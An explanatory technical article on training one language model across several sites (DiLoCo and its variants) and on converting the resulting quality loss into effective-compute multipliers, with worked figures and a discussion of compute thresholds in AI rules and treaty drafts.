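# Expressing distributed-training losses as effective-compute multipliers

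## Training one model across several sites

Distributed training means training one AI model on groups of chips at several sites. Developers normally train a large model at a single site, where very fast cables connect thousands of chips. Slow links between sites force them to change the training method, and the resulting model is often slightly worse than one trained at a single site with the same number of arithmetic operations. Analysts express this loss as an effective-compute multiplier, which is the compute a single-site run would need to reach the same quality divided by the compute the distributed run used. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, equates moving from one site to eight with a 1.5-fold cut in training compute, or a multiplier of about 0.67. Such figures matter to lawmakers and treaty drafters because several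 AI rules, some in force and some proposed, apply above a fixed amount of training compute.

Nearly all the measurements concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large formula with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text enters the formula as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the token budget D is the number of tokens in the whole training run. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over text held back from training. A lower loss means better predictions.

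Some real values make the scale easier to read. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, a Google study, trained a range of models by the standard method and measured a loss of 3.485 for one with 35 million parameters and 2.326 for one with 2.4 billion. Roughly speaking, the small model gave the right token one chance in 33 and the larger model one chance in ten. (Some papers report perplexity instead, which is just e raised to the power of the loss: here about 33 and 10.)

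Training starts from random parameters and improves them in steps. At each step the chips process a batch of tokens, compute the loss on it, and then compute the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. An optimiser, usually AdamW for language models, uses the gradient to move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The number of steps is the token budget divided by the batch size. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so it took about 235,000 steps.

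The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a speed, and FLOP alone is an amount.) Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard formula for the total:

C = 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet at scattered sites. The model had 10 billion parameters and a budget of 1 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

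Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, so N counts only the active ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a ratio of about one active parameter in 18 for DeepSeek-V3. That is about 37 billion active parameters, so training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula gives two runs with the same N and D the same C, even if one trains in a single building and the other across continents, and even if one model turns out better than the other.

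### Why the standard method needs fast links

The standard way to use many chips is data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

This procedure does not reduce model quality, because the loss on a batch is an average and the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a small check that splits a batch into four shards, averages their gradients and compares the result with the gradient of the undivided batch. The two agree to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error.

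In data-parallel training, the groups must exchange one number per parameter at every step. For a model with 1 billion parameters, *The Big Send-off* (2025) calculates that this means 4 gigabytes per step at 32 bits per number. Epoch AI estimated the communication time for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary home connections, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The gradient is 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 21 terabits, and must be sent out and back. Communication alone would take about eight days per step, or about 5,000 years for 235,000 steps. Even at 100 gigabits per second, each exchange would take about seven minutes, and the full run would spend more than three years sending gradients.

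Distance alone does not prevent training across several sites, though. Epoch AI's power-problem article describes a hypothetical data-parallel run of a 72-trillion-parameter model over 23 sites on a 4,800 km fibre ring. Each step moves 1.1 petabits between neighbouring sites. The chips need about five seconds to process a batch, and the plan allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. This requires links of 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The network would cost an estimated $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. NVIDIA has already tried data-parallel training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

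A company that can lay its own fibre can train one model across many sites by the standard method, losing a few percent in time and nothing in model quality. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues for treating this case, training across a few large data centres, separately from decentralised training over weaker connections. Model quality can suffer when the links are too slow for the sites to exchange updates at every step.

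### DiLoCo, step by step

The best-studied answer to slow links is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind as a variant of older methods from federated learning, where many separate devices train a common model. The idea is to let each site train alone for a while and merge the results only now and then. M is the number of copies of the model, normally one per site, and H, the synchronisation interval, is the number of steps each site takes between merges. One round goes like this:

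1. Every site starts from the same shared model, θ.
2. Each site takes H ordinary training steps (the "inner" steps) with AdamW on its own portion of the data. No traffic passes between sites during this time. By the end, site m has a model of its own, θₘ.
3. Each site subtracts its model from the shared one: Δₘ = θ − θₘ. This difference sums up everything the site learned in H steps, and it has as many entries as the model has parameters.
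4. The sites exchange their differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. Every site then receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

The outer optimiser could subtract Δ from θ, which would make the new shared model the plain average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got poor results with this method and used Nesterov momentum instead. Momentum keeps a running total v of past differences, which gives extra weight to directions in which the copies move round after round. The usual rule first sets v to μv + Δ, then subtracts η(Δ + μv) from θ, where μ is the momentum, commonly 0.9, and η is the outer learning rate.

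Suppose two sites train a model with a single parameter that starts at 1.00, and after H steps one site has reached 0.90 and the other 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20 and their average is 0.15, so plain averaging would give 0.85. Suppose also that the momentum v was 0.20 from earlier rounds, with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4. The new v is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.33, the move is 0.4 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.33) ≈ 0.18, and the shared value becomes 0.82. Momentum has moved it past the average of 0.85, but not as far as the second site's 0.80.

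Each merge sends about as much data as one data-parallel step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The 2023 experiments mostly used H = 500, and Charles and colleagues mostly used H = 30. The INTELLECT-1 run used H = 100, and according to Epoch AI the sites computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7. Utilisation, the share of running time that chips spend computing rather than waiting for data, was therefore roughly 84%.

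### Streaming, quantising and sparsifying

Basic DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst, and the chips idle until it arrives. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of three layers and merges them one at a time. Total traffic stays the same, but the peak falls by a factor of eight for a 24-layer model. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit, so they wait less, but the fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives.

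Quantising means sending each number with fewer bits; the streaming experiments used four. Sparsifying means sending only some of the entries in the update, such as the largest. Both make the update less accurate. A common remedy is error feedback, in which each site stores what it did not send and adds it to a later update.

Together these changes remove most of the waiting. For a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens, Douillard and colleagues counted 441 terabytes of traffic between sites for data-parallel training and 1.1 terabytes for streaming DiLoCo. Merging every 100 steps cuts traffic by a factor of 100, and compression cuts it by a further factor of about four. On a link of 1 gigabit per second, they put the running time at 109 hours for data-parallel training and 0.88 hours for streaming DiLoCo, compared with 0.67 hours on a link of unlimited speed. Utilisation on the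 slow link is therefore below 1% for data-parallel training and about 76% for streaming DiLoCo.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the overlap of training and communication without the fragments. Training diverged within about 500 steps in one configuration and 900 in another, which suggests that merging in small fragments keeps the overlap stable. In Google's later *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program merges whatever fragments have arrived once a minimum number of sites has reported, and a site that breaks down no longer halts the others.

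### Why the result differs from single-site training

Faster links or better scheduling can bring utilisation close to 100%, but DiLoCo still doesn't compute the same thing as data-parallel training, because the sites compute their gradients using different model weights.

Take two sites, the simplest optimiser (subtract the gradient times a learning rate γ), and a merge by plain averaging after two steps. Write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients on the two sites' data. On the first step both sites begin at θ, and the average of their moves is exactly the data-parallel move. After it, however, the copies stand apart, at θ₁ = θ − γg₁(θ) and θ₂ = θ − γg₂(θ). Data-parallel training would be at the midpoint between them, θ̄, and would compute both of the next gradients there. The second step therefore uses

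- in data-parallel training: ½ [g₁(θ̄) + g₂(θ̄)]
- with local steps: ½ [g₁(θ₁) + g₂(θ₂)]

The two expressions would agree if each gradient were a linear function of the parameters, with the same slope at both sites. Neural network gradients do not meet these conditions. The discrepancy tends to grow as the copies drift apart, and more local steps allow them to drift further. *PSO-PS* (2020), a paper on merging methods that predates DiLoCo, similarly notes that averaging parameters is mathematically identical to synchronous training only with a merge after every step, and that if merges are badly spaced the copies may diverge so far that their average is a poor model.

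With AdamW, even merging after every step would not make training across sites equivalent to data-parallel training. AdamW rescales each parameter's change using a running record of that parameter's past gradients, and every site keeps its own record. Averaging the rescaled changes is not the same as rescaling the averaged gradient. Douillard and colleagues accordingly state the equivalence only for merging after every step (H = 1) with an inner optimiser that does no such rescaling.

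Local gradients are also noisier than data-parallel gradients because each is computed from fewer tokens. In the comparisons by Charles and colleagues, M sites divide a global batch of B tokens evenly, so each local gradient comes from B/M tokens, or an eighth of the batch with eight sites. The outer step treats the averaged difference Δ as a gradient, but Charles and colleagues point out that it is generally not the gradient of any function, so the step is justified more by its results in practice than by theory.

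The distributed model is not necessarily worse, because the outer momentum step also changes training and can help. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, reached a lower loss than data-parallel training at every size they compared. With several copies, however, the drift and the noise push the loss up. A run can keep every chip busy throughout, perform all of its 6ND operations, and still end with a higher loss than one site would have reached with the same operations. Epoch AI's 1.5-fold figure reflects this effect, since it comes from differences in final loss and includes no waiting time.

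### The limits that rules set

AI regulations set thresholds on training compute because regulators can estimate it early and it tracks capability at least roughly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such a threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that a rule can limit either total compute or processing speed. All the limits below are on total compute.

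| Rule | Status | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | Law | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Training only with approval and monitoring |

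The two statutory figures come from Rahman's May 2026 list. Executive Order 14110 set an earlier American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which lapsed in January 2025.

The treaty draft comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They deliberately set the limit low, arguing that nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities and that better algorithms make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable every year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP suggested in other treaty proposals. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a new run the size of INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10²² FLOP) would need approval and one the size of DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would be illegal, though both are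 below the European figure.

Distributed training matters for these limits because many plans for enforcing them assume that serious training happens in a few large, visible data centres. Some plans would also restrict the speed of links between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a group that trains for 100 steps between merges communicates 100 times less often, which a limit on link speed has to allow for. How worried a regulator should be depends partly on how many chips people can gather outside the large data centres and how good a model those chips can produce. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* does not settle how far low-communication training can keep pace with the largest conventional runs.

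A FLOP threshold counts operations and does not account for the quality lost by training across sites. Suppose eight sites use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train one model, which puts the run over the European threshold. If the 1.5-fold figure held for this run, the model would be no better than one trained at a single site with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. The policy question is therefore how much single-site compute would produce a model as good as the distributed run does. The 1.5-fold figure cannot settle this for a run of that size because it comes from experiments with models of at most 10 billion parameters.

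## What an effective-compute multiplier measures

An effective-compute multiplier compares two amounts of compute that produce the same quality. Let C_dist be the number of FLOP that a distributed run uses, and let Q be the quality it reaches, for example its loss on held-out text. Let C_single(Q) be the number of FLOP that a single-site run needs to reach the same Q. The multiplier is then

m = C_single(Q) / C_dist

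and the compute penalty is its reciprocal, 1/m. Multiplying the distributed run's FLOP by m gives its effective compute. In the eight-site example of the previous section, the penalty is 1.5 and the effective compute is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Most experiments instead hold compute fixed and compare quality. Charles and colleagues trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model on 48 billion tokens, once with the data-parallel method and once with eight DiLoCo copies. The losses were 2.326 and 2.351, so DiLoCo's was 1.1% higher. The equivalent reduction in compute is much larger than 1.1%, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Going from their 1.3-billion-parameter data-parallel run to the 2.4-billion one took 3.4 times the compute and lowered the loss by only 5.4%. By interpolation between those two runs, a single site would need roughly 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match the eight-copy model, which used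 6.9 × 10²⁰. The multiplier is therefore around 0.8, though the exact value depends on the curve used to interpolate.

### Equivalent compute in earlier work

Researchers were converting quality into compute well before anyone applied the idea to distributed training. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later models needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the best needed 44 times less. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out that such estimates depend heavily on the chosen accuracy. Old models can reach an easy target with slightly more compute than newer ones, which makes the newer algorithms look only slightly better, but they may need arbitrarily large amounts to reach a hard target. They calculated that this alone could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

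Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to text. They fitted a scaling law, with terms for improvement over time, to more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They use "effective compute" to mean physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

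The name "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for techniques that improve a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to use a calculator. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C plus the new technique.
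3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach p* without the technique.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If the "technique" is training across several sites, C′/C is the multiplier m, which is normally below 1. Davidson and colleagues could often only put bounds on a technique's gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that uses external tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times more training compute, so Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks is above 20 by an unknown amount.

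The same study shows how much such a number can depend on the test. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language tasks. A multiplier for distributed training is also specific to the metric used to compute it, so one computed from loss may not hold for exam questions.

A multiplier also applies only at a particular scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C): a run that uses method A and compute C performs as well as a run that uses method A′ and compute C/f(C). If A is distributed training and A′ is single-site training, f(C) is the compute penalty of a distributed run of size C. A multiplier describes one point on this curve. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models,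 with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so quoting either figure without its target would mislead. Likewise, a multiplier of 0.67 for eight sites should be quoted with the size of the run it came from.

### Utilisation

A multiplier of 0.67 is different from a utilisation of 67%, though the two are easy to confuse because both express a kind of efficiency. Utilisation depends on the speed of the links and how well the software hides communication delays, not on how good the model is.

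Charles and colleagues simulated the link speed a run needs to reach a given utilisation. The table gives these speeds in gigabits per second, first for 50% utilisation and then for 95%.

| Method | 10-billion-parameter model | Llama 3, 405 billion | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 104.8 / 222.3 | 126.5 / 323.8 | 323.8 / 686.6 |
| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 16.0 / 152.6 | 19.3 / 184.2 | 49.4 / 390.7 |
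| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 1.4 / 23.3 | 2.0 / 33.9 | 4.3 / 72.0 |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.5 / 9.1 | 0.7 / 13.3 | 1.7 / 28.1 |

For the 405-billion-parameter model, merging every 300 steps cuts the link speed needed for 50% utilisation by a factor of about 180. For 95% utilisation, it cuts the required speed by a factor of 24, which is still enough for a data centre to use an ordinary link instead of an unusually fast one.

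These figures don't measure model quality, because no model was trained to produce them. Charles and colleagues estimated how long one training step would take (26 seconds for the 405-billion-parameter model) and used a simulator built by Douillard and colleagues. The simulator lays out the computation and exchanges of every layer as blocks in a schedule and adds up the gaps. It covers only the links between data centres, not those inside them, and it doesn't calculate a loss.

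Charles and colleagues did train smaller models, up to 10 billion parameters, and found that the loss depended on H, the number of steps between merges. Merging at every step gave the worst loss. Above H = 1, for a given model size and number of copies, the loss rose as H grew, though less steeply for larger models. On a link of 13.3 gigabits per second, the 405-billion-parameter run with H = 300 would keep its chips busy 95% of the time. If the pattern from the small models holds, it would also end with a somewhat higher loss than a run that merged every 10 steps over a much faster link. Raising H to remove the waiting may therefore also lower the multiplier.

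### Running time and traffic

Running time is the FLOP count divided by the speed at which the chips really work:

T = C_dist / (P × u)

where P is the combined peak speed of the chips and u the share of that peak they achieve, after waiting and all other delays. The multiplier does not appear in it. It comes in only when one asks how fast a run accumulates *effective* compute, which is m × u × P.

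This example compares data-parallel training with DiLoCo on the same chips over a slow link, assuming for simplicity that waiting is the only delay. Data-parallel training has a multiplier of 1 and a utilisation of 50%, so it gains effective compute at 0.50 of the peak rate. DiLoCo has a multiplier of 0.67 and a utilisation of 95%, so it gains effective compute at 0.64 of the peak rate. DiLoCo therefore reaches the target quality about a fifth sooner but uses 1.5 times as many FLOP. A company that wanted to finish sooner would choose DiLoCo, and a regulator who counts FLOP would record a larger run as a result.

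Reported speedups are therefore easy to mistake for effective-compute multipliers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of its newest DiLoCo variant, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. That figure is a ratio of running times on slow links. A data-parallel run at one site would not have used those links, so 20 is not an effective-compute multiplier.

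Running time can also change while compute and quality stay the same. In an experiment on "scavenging", Google researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens using four copies of the model, and added up to twelve more whenever spare chips became available. Every run used the same number of FLOP. With up to twelve extra copies, the run took 62% of the original time and scored an average of 60.7 on text benchmarks, compared with 60.6 without the extra chips.

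Reductions in traffic are even less directly related to model quality, since a longer interval between merges saves the same amount of data whether the resulting model is good or bad. Traffic doesn't reliably indicate waiting time either, because overlapping training with the exchanges reduces waiting without reducing traffic. Douillard and colleagues preferred to report utilisation for that reason. They also found no sign of worse results when they sent updates at four bits per number, at scales up to about a billion parameters, so traffic fell with no measurable change in the multiplier.

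### Models of the wrong size

Some losses of effective compute are unrelated to slow links. Since C = 6ND, a developer can use a given amount of compute to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, and some splits work much better than others. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended models that were too large for the number of tokens they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice in 2022 with the Chinchilla scaling law. Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of the time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.7 for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

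Distributed training can lead to the opposite mistake. Each site normally holds a full copy of the model, so a group with little memory at each site may have to train a small model for a very long time. Under the 2022 formula, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, a run of 6 × 10²² FLOP reaches the lowest loss with about 12 billion parameters and 0.9 trillion tokens. INTELLECT-1 was close to that, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. If a developer instead uses the same compute to train 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss that a well-proportioned run would reach with only 1 × 10²² FLOP. This sixfold penalty would be the same if the model were trained in a single building.

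Whether the multiplier includes the loss from a badly chosen model size depends on the comparison. Charles and colleagues gave the DiLoCo and data-parallel runs the same model size and the same tokens, so a bad size would hurt both and largely cancel out. Davidson and colleagues require the comparison model to have used the least compute that could reach its performance, so the multiplier for a small distributed model includes both the loss from its size and the loss from distributed training. The like-for-like comparison is the right way to measure the loss from slow links. An estimate of how capable a model a group can build with the sites it has should also include the loss from the wrong size, preferably as a separate number.

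### Decoupled DiLoCo: running time and quality side by side

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is mainly about hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. When all the chips work in step, each failure interrupts the whole cluster. The researchers measured "goodput", the percentage of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. It is broader than utilisation because it also accounts for the time when broken chips are missing.

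In their simulation of 1.2 million chips, ordinary data-parallel training achieved 27% goodput. An elastic version, which drops the failed chips and continues with the rest, reached 58%, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight copies reached 88%. Douillard's announcement shows only the 27% and 88% figures, which makes the advantage look like a factor of about three, but it is a factor of 1.5 over the elastic version.

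None of these ratios is a multiplier, and quality has to be measured on the trained models. The researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens while imposing the simulated failures. At the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, while elastic data-parallel training averaged 69.7 and 59.4. The data-parallel image average varied between 58.5 and 59.4 across failure rates that the researchers say do not affect its quality, so the differences between the methods are within the noise.

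That supports a multiplier close to 1 for this model but does not determine it precisely, because scores change little with compute. Between Google's 2-billion-parameter run on 128 billion tokens and its 5-billion-parameter run on 1 trillion, compute rose about 20-fold and the data-parallel text average rose by 10 points. At that rate, a gap of 0.3 points, too small to notice, would correspond to roughly a tenth of the compute.

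Another of their experiments separates running time from quality much more clearly. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight copies on a mixture of faster and slower chips, and varied the rule for merging. The central program either waited for all eight copies, went ahead as soon as one had reported, or allowed a short "grace window" after the first report for others to join.

| Merge rule | Goodput | Text average | Image average |
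|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight copies | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Go ahead after one copy | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Go ahead after one copy, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, every chip was always busy, but the model was clearly worse because the program usually merged the work of one copy at a time. The grace window restored the quality without reducing goodput, so goodput alone did not distinguish the two runs.

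### Distributed runs that beat their baseline

The formula allows m to exceed 1, and in some measurements it does. At 10 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues measured a loss of 2.086 for DiLoCo with two copies and 2.090 for data-parallel training. Taken literally, DiLoCo's lower loss means that spreading the run over two sites added effective compute.

A single site can also run DiLoCo by dividing its chips into two groups and merging their copies of the model over its own fast cables. It would perform the same operations and end up with the same model, so the best single-site run can never require more compute than the distributed one. A multiplier above 1 therefore means that the baseline was not the best possible single-site run.

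The other results from Charles and colleagues fit this explanation. DiLoCo with a single copy also reached a loss of 2.086 at 10 billion parameters. At 2.4 billion, the losses were 2.326 for data-parallel training, 2.323 for DiLoCo with two copies and 2.317 for DiLoCo with one. The two-copy run therefore has a multiplier slightly above 1 against the data-parallel baseline and slightly below 1 against the single copy. The gain came from the outer momentum step, and training at a single site could have achieved it without slow links.

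### Quality levels out of reach

The definition matches a single-site run to the quality that the distributed run achieved. One could instead calculate how much compute a distributed run would need to match the single-site model. Both methods give the same multiplier if it is constant across scales. Otherwise, their results can differ greatly, and the second method may have no answer. Gundlach and colleagues note that when a method's performance stops improving, the equivalent compute is undefined, or informally infinite, for any target beyond that point.

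Suppose that drift between the copies keeps a distributed run from ever getting below a loss of 2.20, and that a single site reaches 2.20 with 10²¹ FLOP. A distributed run of 10²² FLOP then has a multiplier of at most 0.1, and one of 10²³ FLOP has at most 0.01. Each multiplier is correct for its own run but useless for predicting the next run's, and no amount of distributed compute would match a single-site model with a loss of 2.15. Charles and colleagues saw no plateau like this in models of up to 10 billion parameters, and in their runs the gap between distributed and data-parallel training narrowed as models grew.

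### When factors can be multiplied

A real distributed run may lose quality for several reasons at once: it has many copies of the model, merges them rarely, and compresses the updates. Models that combine several such factors, such as Rahman's, raise the question of when it is legitimate to look up a multiplier for each factor and multiply them together.

Multipliers can be multiplied together when they form a chain, with each measured relative to the run before it. Suppose a single-site run needs 8 × 10²² FLOP to reach some loss, DiLoCo needs 10 × 10²², and DiLoCo with compressed updates needs 12.5 × 10²². Moving from one site to DiLoCo has a multiplier of 8/10 = 0.8, and adding compression to DiLoCo has a multiplier of 10/12.5 = 0.8. Their product, 0.64, is exactly 8/12.5 because the middle term cancels. This works because all three runs reach the same loss and the second multiplier measures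 compression *in a DiLoCo run*. A multiplier for compression in a data-parallel run would be a different number and might not be a valid substitute.

Multiplying the separate gains from several changes can overstate their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting the modern components of a small transformer, both one at a time and together. For the changes made since the first transformers, the product of the separate gains was 3.55x, but the measured combined gain was only 1.33x. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. Part of the gap may be measurement error, since the measured gains were 2.7x and 5.9x when they used individual training curves instead of fitted lines, but the product was too high either way. Their explanation is that removing a component does more damage in a system designed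 around it than in the component's original setting.

Separate effects may not multiply even when the total gap is stable across scales. The old and new transformers in this experiment improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the gap between them hardly depended on scale, but the separate effects still did not multiply. For distributed training, the error from multiplying them could go in either direction. Compression might matter less in a run whose model copies have already drifted apart, or the two kinds of inaccuracy might make each other worse. Only a run with both compression and drift can show which happens.

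By contrast, multiplying utilisation by the multiplier always gives the rate of effective compute, provided both come from the same run. Utilisation is operations per unit of time, and the multiplier is useful operations per operation. In Google's experiment with mixed chips, combining the 100% goodput of the merge rule that doesn't wait with the benchmark scores of the one that does would describe neither run.

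## Converting a loss gap into a compute penalty

The multiplier of about 0.8 for eight copies came from interpolating between two single-site runs. A more general conversion uses a fitted curve of loss against compute for single-site training.

The compute penalty depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating loss to compute. The simplest choice is a power law, in which loss falls towards zero as compute grows. The main alternative adds an irreducible loss that no amount of compute can remove. Both give almost the same penalty for the largest models in the main experiment, but very different penalties for models with lower loss.

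### The sweep

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with both the data-parallel method and DiLoCo. The DiLoCo runs used M = 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies, merged every 30 steps. Every model got 20 training tokens per parameter. (The paper lists 70 million tokens for the smallest model, where this rule gives 700 million. That model's loss lies close to the line through the other sizes, so the lower number is probably a misprint.) They trained on C4, a public collection of web pages, and measured the loss on C4 pages held back from training.

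Each combination of size and method was tuned separately, because a badly tuned run would look like a penalty from distributed training. The search covered learning rates a factor of √2 apart, batch sizes a factor of 2 apart and, for DiLoCo, five outer learning rates from 0.2 to 1.0. Whenever the best result lay at the edge of a grid, the grid was widened. The table gives the lowest loss for each combination, with compute calculated as 6ND.

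| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Data-parallel | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 90 million | 9.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 180 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 |
| 335 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 |
| 550 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
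| 1.3 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 |
| 2.4 billion | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |

With eight copies, the loss is 3.9% above the data-parallel loss at 35 million parameters and 1.1% above it at 2.4 billion. The calculations below use the data-parallel column as the baseline, although a single site could do slightly better by running DiLoCo with one copy.

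### Inverting a power law

Charles and colleagues fitted a power law to the data-parallel column:

L = 18.129 / N^0.0953

This gives loss as a function of model size. To get compute, use the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the compute is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120). Substituting that into the fit gives

L = 18.129 / (C/120)^0.04765

The exponent halves because doubling the model also doubles its token budget, which takes four times the compute. Solving for C:

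C = 120 × (18.129 / L)^20.99

Now write L_single for the data-parallel loss and L_dist for the distributed loss, and divide the compute at L_single by the compute at L_dist. The constants 120 and 18.129 cancel:

penalty = (L_dist / L_single)^20.99

For eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters, the ratio of losses is 2.351 / 2.326 = 1.0107, and raising it to the power 20.99 gives a compute penalty of 1.25. At 35 million parameters, the ratio is 3.621 / 3.485 = 1.039 and the penalty is 2.2.

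Because the exponent is 21, a small loss gap corresponds to a large compute penalty. On this curve, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.2%. A 1% gap is therefore equivalent to about 0.3 of a doubling, or 23% more compute (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). The same formula gives the penalties for the rest of the sweep.

| Parameters | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.15 | 1.51 | 2.23 |
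| 90 million | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| 180 million | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 335 million | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| 550 million | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

Among the eight-copy results, the 35-million-parameter row is the least reliable, because its loss of 3.621 is worse than any data-parallel loss in the sweep. The matching single-site model would have about 23 million parameters, smaller than any model trained, so the penalty of 2.2 relies on extrapolating the curve to smaller models.

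### Measured losses or fitted ones

The calculation above takes both losses from actual runs and uses the fitted curve only for its slope. It is easy to instead read the compute for the distributed loss of 2.351 straight off the curve and compare it with the 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP that the run used. The curve reaches 2.351 at 5.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which gives a penalty of 1.39 instead of 1.25.

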